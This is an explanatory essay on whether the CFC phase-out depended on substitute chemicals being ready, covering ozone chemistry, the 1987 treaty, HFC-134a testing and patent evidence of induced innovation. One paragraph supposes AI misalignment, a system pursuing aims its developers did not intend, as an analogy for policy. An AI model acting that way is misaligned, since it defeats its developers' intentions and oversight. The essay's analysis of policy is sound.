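# Did the CFC phase-out depend on substitutes, and what would that mean for AI?

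## What were CFCs, and how were they phased out?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. For much of the twentieth century manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and car interiors, push hairspray out of cans, puff up plastic foam and clean circuit boards. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorine from these compounds would destroy part of the ozone layer, the region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments signed a treaty to halve their use of CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to stop making them. Since January 2010 the treaty has allowed no production anywhere, with a few very small exemptions, according to *20 Questions and Answers*, a primer from the United Nations Environment Programme.

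People often cite this history as proof that evidence of a hidden hazard can lead firms and governments to show restraint, meaning that they give up something profitable because of the harm it does. Others argue that they gave up rather little, since replacement chemicals were available. Business schools still emphasize these chemicals when they teach the story. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a teaching case about the largest CFC producer, states in its summary that "innovation created the alternative" and that cooperation between firms and governments created the solution.

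### What industry saw in them

The Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts first made CFCs in the 1890s. Their commercial development began in 1928, when Thomas Midgley, Albert Henne and Robert McNary, working for General Motors and its refrigerator division Frigidaire, chose them as refrigerants. A refrigerator cools by letting a liquid evaporate, which absorbs heat, and then compressing the vapour back into a liquid. The fluid therefore has to boil at a convenient temperature and pressure, and because refrigerators leak, it should not be toxic or flammable. CFCs met both requirements. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes them as non-flammable, non-explosive, non-corrosive to metal, odourless and very low in toxicity.

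General Motors' partner DuPont perfected the manufacturing process and sold the product as Freon. Over the next four decades, DuPont and its competitors promoted CFCs for uses beyond refrigeration, as spray propellants, solvents, and blowing agents (the gases that form the bubbles in foam). The main compounds were CFC-11 (CCl₃F); CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂), which was used most heavily in refrigeration and vehicle air conditioning; and CFC-113 (CCl₂FCClF₂), which electronics firms used for cleaning.

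CFCs were also cheap, at $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram in 1987, according to Andersen and colleagues. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported in March 1988 that car mechanics routinely let leftover gas escape when they recharged an air conditioner, because saving it was not worth the trouble. All 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers that American factories built the previous year contained CFCs. World output at the time exceeded a million tons a year, and DuPont made nearly a quarter of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*.

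### How one chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules

The same stability that made CFCs useful also makes them hazardous. They break down slowly in the lower atmosphere, and rain does not wash them out, so they drift for years until some reach the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up and holds most of the planet's ozone. UNEP calculates that all the ozone in the atmosphere, if brought down to the ground, would form a layer only about three millimetres thick.

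Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms (O₃). Sunlight makes it by splitting ordinary oxygen (O₂) into single atoms, each of which joins another O₂, and natural reactions remove it again at about the same rate. CFCs upset that balance. High in the stratosphere the ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule, and the free atom enters a cycle of two reactions:

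Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, chlorine monoxide reacts with a single oxygen atom, producing O₂ and freeing the chlorine. Together, the reactions give O₃ + O → 2 O₂. Chlorine is a catalyst here because it destroys ozone without being used up. Other reactions sometimes interrupt the cycle. For instance, chlorine can take hydrogen from methane and remain as hydrogen chloride until another reaction releases it. The cycle ends permanently only when the chlorine sinks into the lower atmosphere and rain removes it. UNEP estimates that a single atom may destroy "many thousands" of ozone molecules before then.

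CFCs damage the ozone layer long after they are released. F. Sherwood Rowland, one of the two chemists who had warned about CFCs, told the Los Angeles Times in 1987 that ozone loss would worsen for 20 years even if all releases stopped that day, and that 40% of the CFCs then in the air would still be there in 2100.

This chemistry also suggests how to make less harmful relatives of the CFCs. One way is to add hydrogen to the molecule. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still contain chlorine, but reactive fragments in the lower atmosphere attack the bond between hydrogen and carbon, so most HCFC molecules break down early and rain removes much of their chlorine before it can rise. Scientists compare gases by their ozone depletion potential, which is the ozone loss from continuous emission of a given mass of a gas divided by the loss from the same mass of CFC-11, so CFC-11 scores 1. According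 to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, HCFC-123, one of the compounds DuPont hoped to sell as a replacement, has less than 2% of the ozone depletion potential of CFC-12.

The other way is to leave chlorine out. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain only hydrogen, fluorine and carbon. Their fluorine ends up in forms that do not attack ozone, so their ozone depletion potential is zero. But many HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, so governments placed controls on them in 2016. Industry moved first to HCFCs and then to HFCs, so the earliest chemical replacements also destroyed ozone, though less than CFCs did.

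### From the hypothesis to the phase-out

- 1974: Rowland and Mario Molina, at the University of California, Irvine, propose that CFCs will release ozone-destroying chlorine in the stratosphere.
- 17 March 1978: US agencies ban CFC propellants in all but "essential" sprays, which by the estimate of EPA (1993), the US Environmental Protection Agency, cut aerosol use by about 95%.
- May 1985: Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, report what the press soon calls the ozone hole.
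- September 1986: The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade group of American producers and users, announces a change of policy, and DuPont follows with support for a worldwide limit on emissions.
- 16 September 1987: In Montreal, 24 nations and the European Commission sign a protocol to cut CFCs by 50%.
- 24 March 1988: DuPont announces that it will phase out its CFC production entirely.
- 29 June 1990: In London, 93 nations agree to end production by the close of the century, as the Roanoke Times (1990) reported the next day.
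- 1992: In Copenhagen, governments extend the treaty's controls to HCFCs.

The ozone hole surprised researchers. Models had suggested that total ozone would change little for at least another decade, and specialists often took results for northern mid-latitudes as a guide to the whole globe. By 1984 the spring ozone layer over Britain's Halley station in Antarctica was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. In 1985 Farman and colleagues proposed that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine, but other scientists looked to natural causes. Research aircraft later provided strong evidence for chlorine's role when they found chlorine monoxide, the intermediate product in the cycle above, in the depleted air. That expedition finished in October 1987, some weeks after countries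 signed the Montreal Protocol.

The treaty froze CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then required a cut of 20% by mid-1994 and another 30% by mid-1999. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and industrial countries could make some extra CFCs for export to them. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, put the real reduction at about 35%. Countries did not agree to a phase-out, which means ending production, until they met in London in 1990. There, industrial countries also agreed to a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change.

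The treaty came six months before DuPont's reversal. In a September 1986 position statement, the company said that current emissions posed no immediate hazard but that it was "prudent to limit" them worldwide while research continued. DuPont was supporting a ceiling, and when governments went further and adopted cuts, a company spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that there was no need for them. In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, and early in March its chairman refused. The company changed course three weeks later, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a teaching resource from the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

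DuPont's reasons for its March 1988 announcement cannot explain why governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, but its shift in 1986 might. Maxwell and Briscoe treat that shift as the critical moment in the controversy and the 1988 announcement as an acceleration of a course already set. Even the 1988 promise was conditional. A spokeswoman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* that DuPont expected to phase out most CFCs by the end of the century if it could find non-toxic substitutes and a commercial way of making them.

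### What it means for a substitute to be ready

A substitute is anything that takes the place of the restricted thing, whether another chemical, a different process, or simply doing without. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15% of the uses that had relied on ozone-depleting substances had switched to other fluorine-based chemicals. The rest had moved to unrelated technologies, better containment, or no replacement.

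Much of the disagreement about the CFC case comes from different meanings of "available". The published version of DuPont's 1986 statement discusses replacements under the heading "Alternatives Available", but says the new compounds were roughly five years from volume production. It helps to distinguish four levels of readiness.

A substitute is *known* once someone has identified it on paper or in the laboratory. HFC-134a was at this level for years. DuPont identified it as a replacement for Freon in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, but in March 1988 it still faced at least five years of health and environmental trials. Joseph Steed, an environmental manager at DuPont, told the Los Angeles Times that it looked good but that there were no guarantees. DuPont had reason to be cautious, because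 a promising solvent had recently proved highly toxic partway through a two-year animal study, and biologists had advised the company not to count on it.

A substitute is *tested* once someone has shown it to be safe and workable. The closest example is a water-based process for cleaning electronics that AT&T announced in January 1988. Andersen and colleagues describe it as just as effective as CFC-113. Other electronics firms only began pledging to give up CFC solvents that year, so a working method existed well before the industry adopted one.

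A substitute is *commercial* when producers make it at scale and at a price users can afford. HCFC-22 (which DuPont still called CFC-22 in 1986) was commercial long before the ozone dispute. It dates from the 1930s and had cooled American homes since the 1940s. DuPont was already making it in large quantities, but it could replace more CFC-12 only if manufacturers developed suitable refrigerators and air conditioners.

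A *drop-in* substitute avoids that last obstacle because it works in existing equipment. HCFC-22 is probably the closest example, this time in foam food packaging. After the US Food and Drug Administration approved it as a blowing agent in place of CFC-12, packaging firms pledged to stop using CFCs within a year. The same compound could be nearly a drop-in for a foam factory but require a major redesign by a refrigerator maker, so a substitute's readiness has to be judged separately for each use.

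Substitutes also did not always move through the levels in order. In 1988 the press described HFC-134a as a direct replacement for CFCs in many products, although nobody had finished testing it. Carmakers later had to check which lubricants and materials were compatible with it.

### Three claims about the substitutes

Writers who credit substitutes with the phase-out may mean any of three things, and the evidence that bears on each is different.

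People who say the phase-out depended on substitutes may mean that without one, governments would not have acted and DuPont would not have given way. *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, leans this way when it lists substitutes "close at hand" among the key factors in the treaty's success. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the switch was feasible because producers had identified alternatives by the early 1980s. Evidence that governments restricted uses for which nobody had a substitute would count against the claim. Testing it also requires specifying how ready a substitute had to be, since the claim that politicians never act without a known candidate is far weaker than the claim that they never act without a commercial product.

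If substitutes triggered the action on CFCs, there should have been a technical advance shortly before the decision to act. In 1986, European producers feared that a laboratory breakthrough was behind DuPont's new policy. But substitutes could have been necessary without being the trigger. DuPont could have known for a decade about HFC-134a, and any later phase-out could have required it, without the chemical causing one until something else gave governments a reason to act.

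The most modest claim is that substitutes made action easier. On this view, governments would have restricted CFCs anyway, perhaps later or less severely, but the prospect of replacements lowered the cost and softened the opposition. The Dialogue Earth article mixes this claim with stronger ones. Its title calls technology "the key factor", while its text says only that technical advances "helped to grease the skids" for policy. It also quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who saw a chicken-and-egg problem. Substitutes would not come without regulation, and many people believed that regulation could not come without at least "the promise of substitutes". Policymakers would have to believe such a promise, but it could exist years before a tested chemical did.

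The same distinction applies to artificial intelligence, where the hazard is misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. Researchers might trace misalignment to a particular method of training, the process that shapes a model's behaviour. Some of the evidence could come from interpretability, the study of what a model represents internally and why it acts as it does. Ordinary users could not see the fault, just as they could not see chlorine in the stratosphere, so specialists would have to demonstrate it. If the CFC phase-out required a substitute, such a demonstration might achieve little until developers had another way to train their models. If substitutes only made action easier, the evidence could be enough for action to begin.

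## Were the substitutes ready in 1987 and 1988?

Substitutes were not ready for most uses. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, HCFC-22 was the only one of the four main candidates on sale in large quantities, and it could replace CFCs in only some uses. Chemists had made the other three, HFC-134a, HCFC-123 and HCFC-141b, in the laboratory years earlier, but nobody had finished testing them for toxicity or built a commercial plant to make them. This was still true in March 1988, when DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

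### The research that producers abandoned

Finding candidate substitutes was the easy part. Edward Parson, a law professor at the University of Michigan who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, described the early work in a reply published by the American environmental magazine Grist. He wrote that once CFCs came under suspicion in 1974, any competent chemist could work out that a couple of dozen similar compounds might do less damage to ozone. Over the next few years, DuPont, Allied, Britain's ICI and France's Atochem established that these compounds could be made. The firms also began measuring the properties that determine whether a fluid will work in a refrigerator, such as how its vapour pressure changes with temperature.

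In 1979 DuPont reported that these alternatives were possible in principle but, in Parson's paraphrase, that all of them had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs, and would each take ten years of research to develop. The threat of broad American regulation then receded after lasting only a few months, and DuPont and the other producers stopped their programmes within a year. Maxwell and Briscoe also date the end of DuPont's funding to the early 1980s, and report that all the replacements its scientists had identified proved too toxic or too costly. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman in 1988, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

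DuPont had reason to stress the obstacles, since it was resisting regulation at the time, but its assessment agrees with one that EPA commissioned from the Radian Corporation. Radian found in 1987 that development of most of the alternatives had stopped because they performed worse than CFCs and cost more to make, according to *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), a review of EPA's work by the US General Accounting Office. Radian's assessment was not wholly independent, however, because producers and users had already studied all the chemicals it reviewed.

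In mid-1986 EPA asked DuPont to present at a workshop what it knew about alternatives. According to Parson, the company repeated what it had said in 1979 and had done no more research since. Yet in a statement published that September, DuPont estimated that volume production of alternatives was only about five years away. If it had done no new research, technical progress is unlikely to explain the shorter estimate. DuPont may have been assuming a larger effort now that regulation looked likely again.

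### What the new chemicals would cost

Estimates of the substitutes' cost rose after 1979, partly because people were estimating different things. DuPont had said they would cost at least twice as much as CFCs. Andersen and colleagues recount that in 1987 a team of experts from five countries, assembled by EPA, expected the new chemicals to cost three to five times as much to produce, or roughly $4 to $9 a kilogram at the CFC prices of the time. Maxwell and Briscoe give a projected selling price of five to ten times that of CFC-11 and CFC-12. The two estimates do not necessarily conflict, because a selling price also has to cover profit and recoup investment in new plants.

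These multiples were less of an obstacle than they sound, because the refrigerant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator or air conditioner. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that a substitute could cost several times as much as a CFC without greatly changing the price of the finished product, if it needed no changes to equipment or manufacturing. In 1987 no candidate for refrigerators or cars met that condition.

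### Where each candidate stood

HCFC-22, already standard in home air conditioners, had about 5% of the ozone-depleting capacity of CFC-11 and CFC-12, according to GAO. But ICI announced that it would not sell HCFC-22 for personal care aerosols because of some adverse results in toxicity tests.

HFC-134a was the leading candidate to replace CFC-12. In *CF134a as a Substitute Refrigerant for CFC12* (1988), Hans Spauschus of the Georgia Tech Research Institute called the properties of the two chemicals "strikingly similar" and noted that a 1971 patent had already proposed a mixture of them for car air conditioners. Car air conditioning was the most important market, accounting for 39% of the 318 million pounds (about 144,000 tonnes) of CFC-12 that Americans used in 1986. Home refrigerators and freezers accounted for only 7%.

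HCFC-123 and HCFC-141b were candidates to replace CFC-11, which foam makers used to blow insulation. An international committee that EPA convened in early 1987 ranked HCFC-123 and HFC-134a as the most promising of the new compounds, mainly because laboratories had completed short-term toxicity tests on both. *Potentially acceptable substitutes for the chlorofluorocarbons*, a paper from the American producer Allied-Signal, presented calculations that HCFC-141b would be a more efficient blowing agent than CFC-11 and that HCFC-123 would be less efficient. Foaming experiments supported the calculations.

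These four compounds were least promising for electronics firms, which cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113. EPA listed other industrial solvents that could technically replace it, but regulators were already reviewing several of them, including methylene chloride and trichloroethylene, for health risks. In August 1988 the agency said that greater use of chlorinated solvents under such review was not an acceptable alternative to CFCs. AT&T's water-based process, announced in January 1988, avoided this problem but came four months too late to reassure the negotiators in Montreal.

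The table shows how far the main options had come in each use by March 1988.

| Use | Candidate | Level of readiness | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household refrigeration | HFC-134a | Known | Long-term toxicity tests, a commercial plant, a lubricant, work on compressors |
| Household refrigeration | HCFC-22 | Commercial as a chemical, but not in this use | Refrigerators designed for it |
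| Car air conditioning | HFC-134a | Known | As for refrigerators, plus suitable seals and gaskets |
| Car air conditioning | HCFC-22 | Commercial as a chemical, but not in this use | Air conditioners designed for it |
| Foam food packaging | HCFC-22 | Commercial and nearly drop-in | Little beyond the changeover itself |
| Insulating foam | HCFC-123 | Known, with early toxicity tests complete | Long-term toxicity tests, a commercial plant |
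| Insulating foam | HCFC-141b | Known | Long-term toxicity tests, a commercial plant |
| Electronics cleaning | Water-based process | Tested | Adoption by manufacturers |

### What remained to be done

Making HFC-134a was harder than making a CFC. At a conference in January 1988, producers described a two-step synthesis, followed by complex separations to make the product pure enough for a refrigerator. The samples Spauschus received varied in purity, and the most recent were 99.7% HFC-134a. To supply a national market, producers would need catalysts and separation equipment that could make and purify HFC-134a continuously and cheaply.

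Toxicity tests took longer than anything else on the list. GAO describes three tiers of tests. The first covers the immediate effects of breathing, swallowing or touching the chemical, and the second covers repeated exposure, including damage to genes and to developing young. Laboratories can finish both within a year. The third tier, which takes several years, covers cancer and other effects of lifetime exposure, and harm to reproduction over several generations of animals. In early 1987, neither of the two leading candidates had undergone third-tier testing.

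A promising compound had a real chance of failing. In March 1987 EPA's toxic substances office reviewed six candidates: HFC-134a and HCFC-123, -124, -132b, -133a and -141b. DuPont had ruled out HCFC-133a in January, along with two compounds outside the six, because preliminary tests had shown unacceptable toxicity. In May the company reported early adverse signs for HCFC-132b. The EPA office also suspected that HCFC-123 might cause tumours, because the structurally similar HCFC-133a had done so in rats.

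Engineers using HFC-134a faced a separate problem with oil. Some of the oil that lubricates a refrigerator's compressor travels round the circuit with the refrigerant. CFC-12 mixes with mineral oil in any proportion, so it carries the oil back to the compressor. Spauschus found that HFC-134a and mineral oil did not mix at all, even at 65°C. Manufacturers could redesign their machines, which would be expensive and risky, or look for a new lubricant. Spauschus favoured a new lubricant, but the synthetic oils he had tried were not ready either. Some of the popular ones dissolved less HFC-134a as they grew warmer, a serious drawback in a system that runs over a wide range of temperatures. Each of the others had at least one property that needed improvement, and some of the better ones were much more expensive than existing oils.

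The absence of chlorine in HFC-134a may also have made lubrication harder. When metal parts rub together inside a compressor, CFC-12 can break down at the hot spots and leave a film of iron chloride that acts as a solid lubricant. HFC-134a was too stable to be relied on for that. It still gave acceptable to outstanding results in bench tests with experimental oils, so the concern may have been exaggerated, though only trials in real compressors could settle it. Because HFC-134a was so stable, the electronic leak detectors that service engineers used could not detect it. But it showed no sign of decomposing after up to 21 days at 175°C in contact with metals and oils, and Spauschus did not expect its chemical stability to be a limiting problem.

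Equipment makers would have needed years of work even with a perfect refrigerant. Cars needed seals and gaskets that would hold the new gas, and the sealed units in household refrigerators had to run reliably for more than 15 years. Arnold Braswell, president of the Air-Conditioning and Refrigeration Institute, told Congress in May 1989 that redesign and field testing normally took five to ten years after a refrigerant became available (quoted in Shedlick, Link and Scott, 1998, *Economic Assessment of the NIST Alternative Refrigerants Research Program*). Braswell represented an industry that wanted more time, but designers did lack basic data. NIST, the US government's measurement laboratory, began a formal programme on alternative refrigerants only in 1987 and released its software for calculating their properties in January 1990.

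Appliance makers also had to meet a new energy law. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported in August 1988 that manufacturers would have to redesign about 59% of that year's models just to meet the law's 1990 standard. They had relied on CFCs to improve efficiency, and nobody had found a replacement that worked as well.

### Rivals test the chemicals together

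In January 1988 more than a dozen American, European and Japanese producers announced the Program for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing (PAFT) to share some of this work. Otherwise each would have had to run the same slow and expensive animal studies on the same compounds. The companies chose to test HFC-134a and HCFC-123, and in May they agreed on contracts with laboratories.

PAFT's chairman told GAO that all the tests were standard. The first tests checked for short-term toxicity, irritation of the eyes and skin, and damage to genetic material. Other early experiments would set the doses for two-year inhalation studies in animals. The chairman expected the programme to take five to seven years. A smaller group of producers paid for similar work on HCFC-141b, which they expected to finish in about five years. PAFT later took on HCFC-141b and several other compounds, and was virtually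 complete by late 1995, according to *Industry's cooperative effort to test the health and safety of selected fluorocarbon alternatives*, a summary of its results.

The companies set up a companion programme, the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS), to find out what the new chemicals would do in the air. Its 1989 report, part of the *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone*, examined their potential to damage the ozone layer, affect ozone lower in the atmosphere and warm the climate. Researchers also had to work out how each compound would break down, because a harmless gas can leave harmful products. The report reviewed AFEAS evidence on whether those products would poison people or injure plants.

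The dates suggest that the treaty did not rest on tested substitutes. Individual companies had been running toxicity tests, but they did not announce PAFT, their joint testing programme, until four months after governments had agreed to halve CFC use. PAFT's members had not yet agreed on laboratory contracts when DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

### What DuPont and its rivals spent

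In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, the political scientist Robert Falkner reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. The company decided to revive the programme in 1986, then committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. GAO gives the same figure for 1988 but says the money covered production as well as research.

The figure of $70 million over five years in the 1970s is harder to accept at face value. It comes to $14 million a year, or roughly $28 million in 1988 dollars, since American consumer prices roughly doubled between the late 1970s and 1988. The abandoned programme would then have been almost as large as the one DuPont was running at full speed in 1988. Parson describes the earlier work as preliminary, and Falkner's sources are trade journals from 1988 and 1989, when DuPont had good reason to advertise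 its long commitment. The sum may include research that other accounts would classify differently.

Falkner calls DuPont's effort the largest of the late 1980s, but its rivals were also spending heavily. GAO reports that ICI was putting about $83 million into the search for substitutes and had two pilot plants, which make small quantities while engineers work out the process. Allied-Signal planned to spend more than $250 million over ten years. In March 1988 it partnered with Atochem, and the two companies aimed to supply customers with trial quantities of HFC-134a, HCFC-123 and HCFC-141b by the end of the year.

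DuPont and Atochem expanded HCFC production while developing HFCs. ICI moved more decisively towards HFCs and added no new HCFC capacity. It also tried to persuade customers and the British government that an early switch was feasible. Governments left nearly all the work of developing substitutes to industry. EPA and the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for American power companies, each contributed $106,000 to the first year of a university project on back-up compounds, a tiny amount compared with DuPont's budget.

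### The forecasts and what happened

In March 1988, DuPont still expected safety tests to take five years or more, which meant a launch in 1993 at the earliest. Allied-Signal gave the Los Angeles Times the same estimate for its own alternatives. According to Falkner, trade press forecasts that year also put commercial-scale production of HFC-134a no earlier than 1993. When ICI announced its plans in September, it still expected testing to keep its alternatives off the market for at least five years. DuPont was more optimistic by then and said HFC-134a would be on sale by the early 1990s.

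The first plants opened sooner than most of these forecasts predicted. In 1989 DuPont announced that it would begin commercial production by the end of 1990. ICI started its programme in 1987 and had opened a plant at Runcorn, in northern England, by the end of 1990 (Lee-Mortimer 1994, *Meeting the Challenge*). In 1991 DuPont brought out its first refrigerants under Suva, its brand name for HFC products, according to *DuPont Scientist Works to Develop Safer Refrigerants*.

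Carmakers followed quickly. Mercedes-Benz's *Service Equipment for Refrigerant R 134a* (1991), a bulletin for American dealers, says that the company had used HFC-134a in the air conditioners of one model since 24 June 1991. Nissan's engineers took about three years to develop their system, according to *Development of an Automotive Air Conditioning System Using the HFC-134a Refrigerant*. Braswell had called five to ten years normal. American cars began to switch with the 1992 model year, and the switch in new vehicles ended with the 1995 model year, according to EPA's *Refrigerant Transition Environmental Impacts*.

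The supply of HFC-134a grew slowly at first, according to AFEAS's *HFC-134a Production and release data*, which covers the companies that reported to AFEAS.

| Year | HFC-134a produced (tonnes) | Progress in cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 200 | |
| 1991 | 2,200 | Mercedes-Benz fits it to its first model |
| 1992 | 6,400 | Nissan schedules its first model for March |
| 1993 | 26,500 | Nissan aims to have it in all new North American models by the end of the year |
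| 1994 | 50,400 | |
| 1995 | 73,800 | All new American vehicles use it from this model year |

HFC-134a output in 1990 was tiny compared with the 144,000 tonnes of CFC-12 that Americans had used in 1986, and in 1992 it was still less than a twentieth of that amount. Production then rose fourfold in 1993, the year the forecasters had named. The first plant opened earlier than they had predicted, but they were roughly right about when carmakers could buy HFC-134a in bulk.

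Producers saved part of the time by taking a financial risk. Normally a producer would wait for the long-term toxicity results before deciding whether to build a commercial plant, but DuPont announced commercial production of HFC-134a in September 1988, four months after PAFT's members had agreed on their laboratory contracts. If the chemical had failed its tests, as HCFC-133a had, the company could have lost much of its investment. Spauschus had argued that year that chemical producers, toxicologists and equipment makers would have to work in parallel to meet the target dates for ending CFC-12. The forecasts would have been more accurate if these groups had worked one after another.

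HFC-134a was not a drop-in replacement for CFC-12, even after it became commercially available. Mercedes-Benz dealers had to buy special equipment to service it, and older cars could use it only after a conversion. According to IGSD (2025), a history by people who took part in the switch, regulators let only certified technicians buy CFC-12 for the cars that still ran on it, and trained those technicians to repair leaks before refilling the system.

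## Which came first, the substitutes or the treaty?

For refrigerators, car air conditioners and insulating foam, the treaty came first. Governments agreed to halve CFC use in September 1987, and most of the work that turned laboratory candidates into products came afterwards. This is the opposite of a popular account, in which firms already had replacements and so governments found it easy to sign.

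### Several versions of one claim

In August 2002, the New York Times attributed the agreement's success largely to substitutes that "were readily available". *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) quotes that sentence as typical, along with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's claim that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives. A similar claim in a 2011 report by the science communication scholar Matthew Nisbet led Grist to ask Parson what had really happened.

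The claim that substitutes came first is still repeated. In a June 2026 blog post, Florian Jehn wrote that the major producers came to support a phase-out, but that this "only happened after substitutes were found". He took the history from a 2019 book chapter by Albrecht and Parker, so his post adds no new evidence. According to Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), published a month earlier, DuPont spent years calling alternatives technically impossible, then announced soon after the treaty was signed that it had workable ones. That order is closer to the real dates, but the account makes the chemistry sound too easy, because DuPont had not finished testing the replacements.

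Other writers describe the substitutes in looser terms. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, says that substitutes "were becoming available at low cost". Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) attributes the favourable balance of benefits and costs largely to "available or likely substitutes", and "likely" is a much easier standard to meet than "readily available".

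Even the strong version is true for spray cans. Grundmann points out that when American consumers turned against CFC propellants in the 1970s, companies could offer roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and cans filled with butane, all of which used existing technology. European manufacturers were still using CFC propellants in 1987, so their governments could still make this easy cut. The United States had already made it, so further American cuts had to come from refrigeration, foam and solvents.

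### The story of DuPont's secret

Although nobody was selling HFC-134a in 1987, one could still suppose that DuPont had solved the main problems and was keeping quiet. Parson traces this idea to a 1993 article in the journal *International Environmental Affairs*. He writes that the article was based on interviews with ICI executives and "uncritically repeated" what they said. According to the executives, DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, and the American delegation pushed the treaty through so that international rules would favour DuPont over its European competitors.

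Parson does not name the article, but his description fits *Green Consciousness or Dollar Diplomacy?*, James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner's study of Britain's response to ozone depletion, which the journal published that year.

ICI's executives had grounds for suspicion. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont and other US manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American ban on CFC sprays, while ICI and Atochem went on selling propellants in Europe. Worldwide limits would reduce that disadvantage, so an American company that asked for them plausibly had its competitors in mind. But this commercial motive is not evidence that the company had invented a substitute.

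Maxwell later studied the same events from DuPont's side in the 1997 article with Briscoe. Weiner also contributed to the article, and DuPont officials helped with the research. Maxwell and Briscoe stress the company's commercial interests throughout. A breakthrough would have supported their argument, but they mention one only as something that European producers feared, and they describe DuPont's progress on substitutes as "limited". DuPont's officials may have been protecting the company's reputation, just as ICI's executives had reason to think the worst of a rival, so interviews at either company were unlikely to settle the matter.

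### Counting inventions

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed the treaty had brought about the substitutes. In his words, it was "moving industry in directions that two years earlier had been considered impossible". Dugoua notes that the only evidence he cited was articles from the New York Times and a chemical industry magazine.

Economists call the effect he had in mind induced innovation. When a rule or a price makes an old technology more expensive, firms put more effort into inventing alternatives. A treaty can have this effect as soon as governments sign it, if firms expect it to bind them. Firms had reason to expect the Montreal Protocol to bind them because it restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join.

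Dugoua (2021), in a working paper also titled *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, looked for the effect in patents and scientific articles. The Review of Economics and Statistics accepted the study in June 2023 and published it as Dugoua (2025). The main estimates are the same in the working paper and the June 2023 text.

The study follows 14 molecules. Twelve come from the list that producers examined in AFEAS, their joint environmental study. Dugoua added two foam-blowing compounds that appear in histories of the treaty. A compound can have dozens of names (HCFC-22 has 39 others), so Dugoua collected them from a chemical database and searched for all of them in about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million articles. The search found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles mentioning at least one of the molecules. Dugoua dated each patent by its application date,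 which is closer to the invention than the grant date is.

A rise after 1987 would prove little by itself, since chemical research might have been growing anyway. For comparison, Dugoua used molecules that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. She chose them from 171 substances that American law classes as hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, and left out three that firms had proposed as CFC substitutes. Congress ordered new limits on these pollutants in 1990, so Dugoua stopped counting patents at 1992 and articles at 1995 to keep that law from distorting the comparison.

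One of the two methods, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the substitutes:

effect = (S after − S before) − (P after − P before)

Here S is the average number of documents a year that mention a given substitute, and P is the same average for a pollutant. The calculation assumes that without the treaty both would have changed by the same amount. To make that plausible, Dugoua picked the 28 pollutants whose counts had followed the trend most similar to the substitutes' before 1987, and adjusted for differences in the documents' subjects. By this measure, the treaty added about 21 patents a year for each substitute to an earlier average of 5.4, an increase of almost 400%. It added about 13 articles a year to an earlier average of 2.2, an increase of 576%, although the paper's introduction gives a round 500%.

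The other method, synthetic control, treats all 14 substitutes as one. Dugoua counted the documents that mentioned any of them and compared that count with a weighted average of the counts for pollutants, choosing the weights so that the average matched the substitutes' record up to 1985. The gap between the two after 1987 is the treaty's estimated effect, 84 extra patents and 49 extra articles a year. To check whether such a gap could arise by chance, Dugoua repeated the procedure for each pollutant as though the treaty had applied to it. From 1989, the patent gap for the substitutes was larger than most of the gaps for the pollutants.

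| Estimate | Patents | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple before-and-after comparison | +551% | +594% |
| Difference-in-differences | almost +400% | +576% |
| Synthetic control | +135% | +177% |
| First clear effect, difference-in-differences | 1989 | 1990 |
| First clear effect, synthetic control | 1989 | 1992 |

The lower estimates are probably safer. Nearly 40% of the patents mention more than one substitute, and difference-in-differences counts each of these once per molecule, so 3,270 patents become 5,999 observations. If later patents tended to list more molecules, counting them this way would exaggerate the rise. Synthetic control counts each patent only once and still implies that patenting more than doubled.

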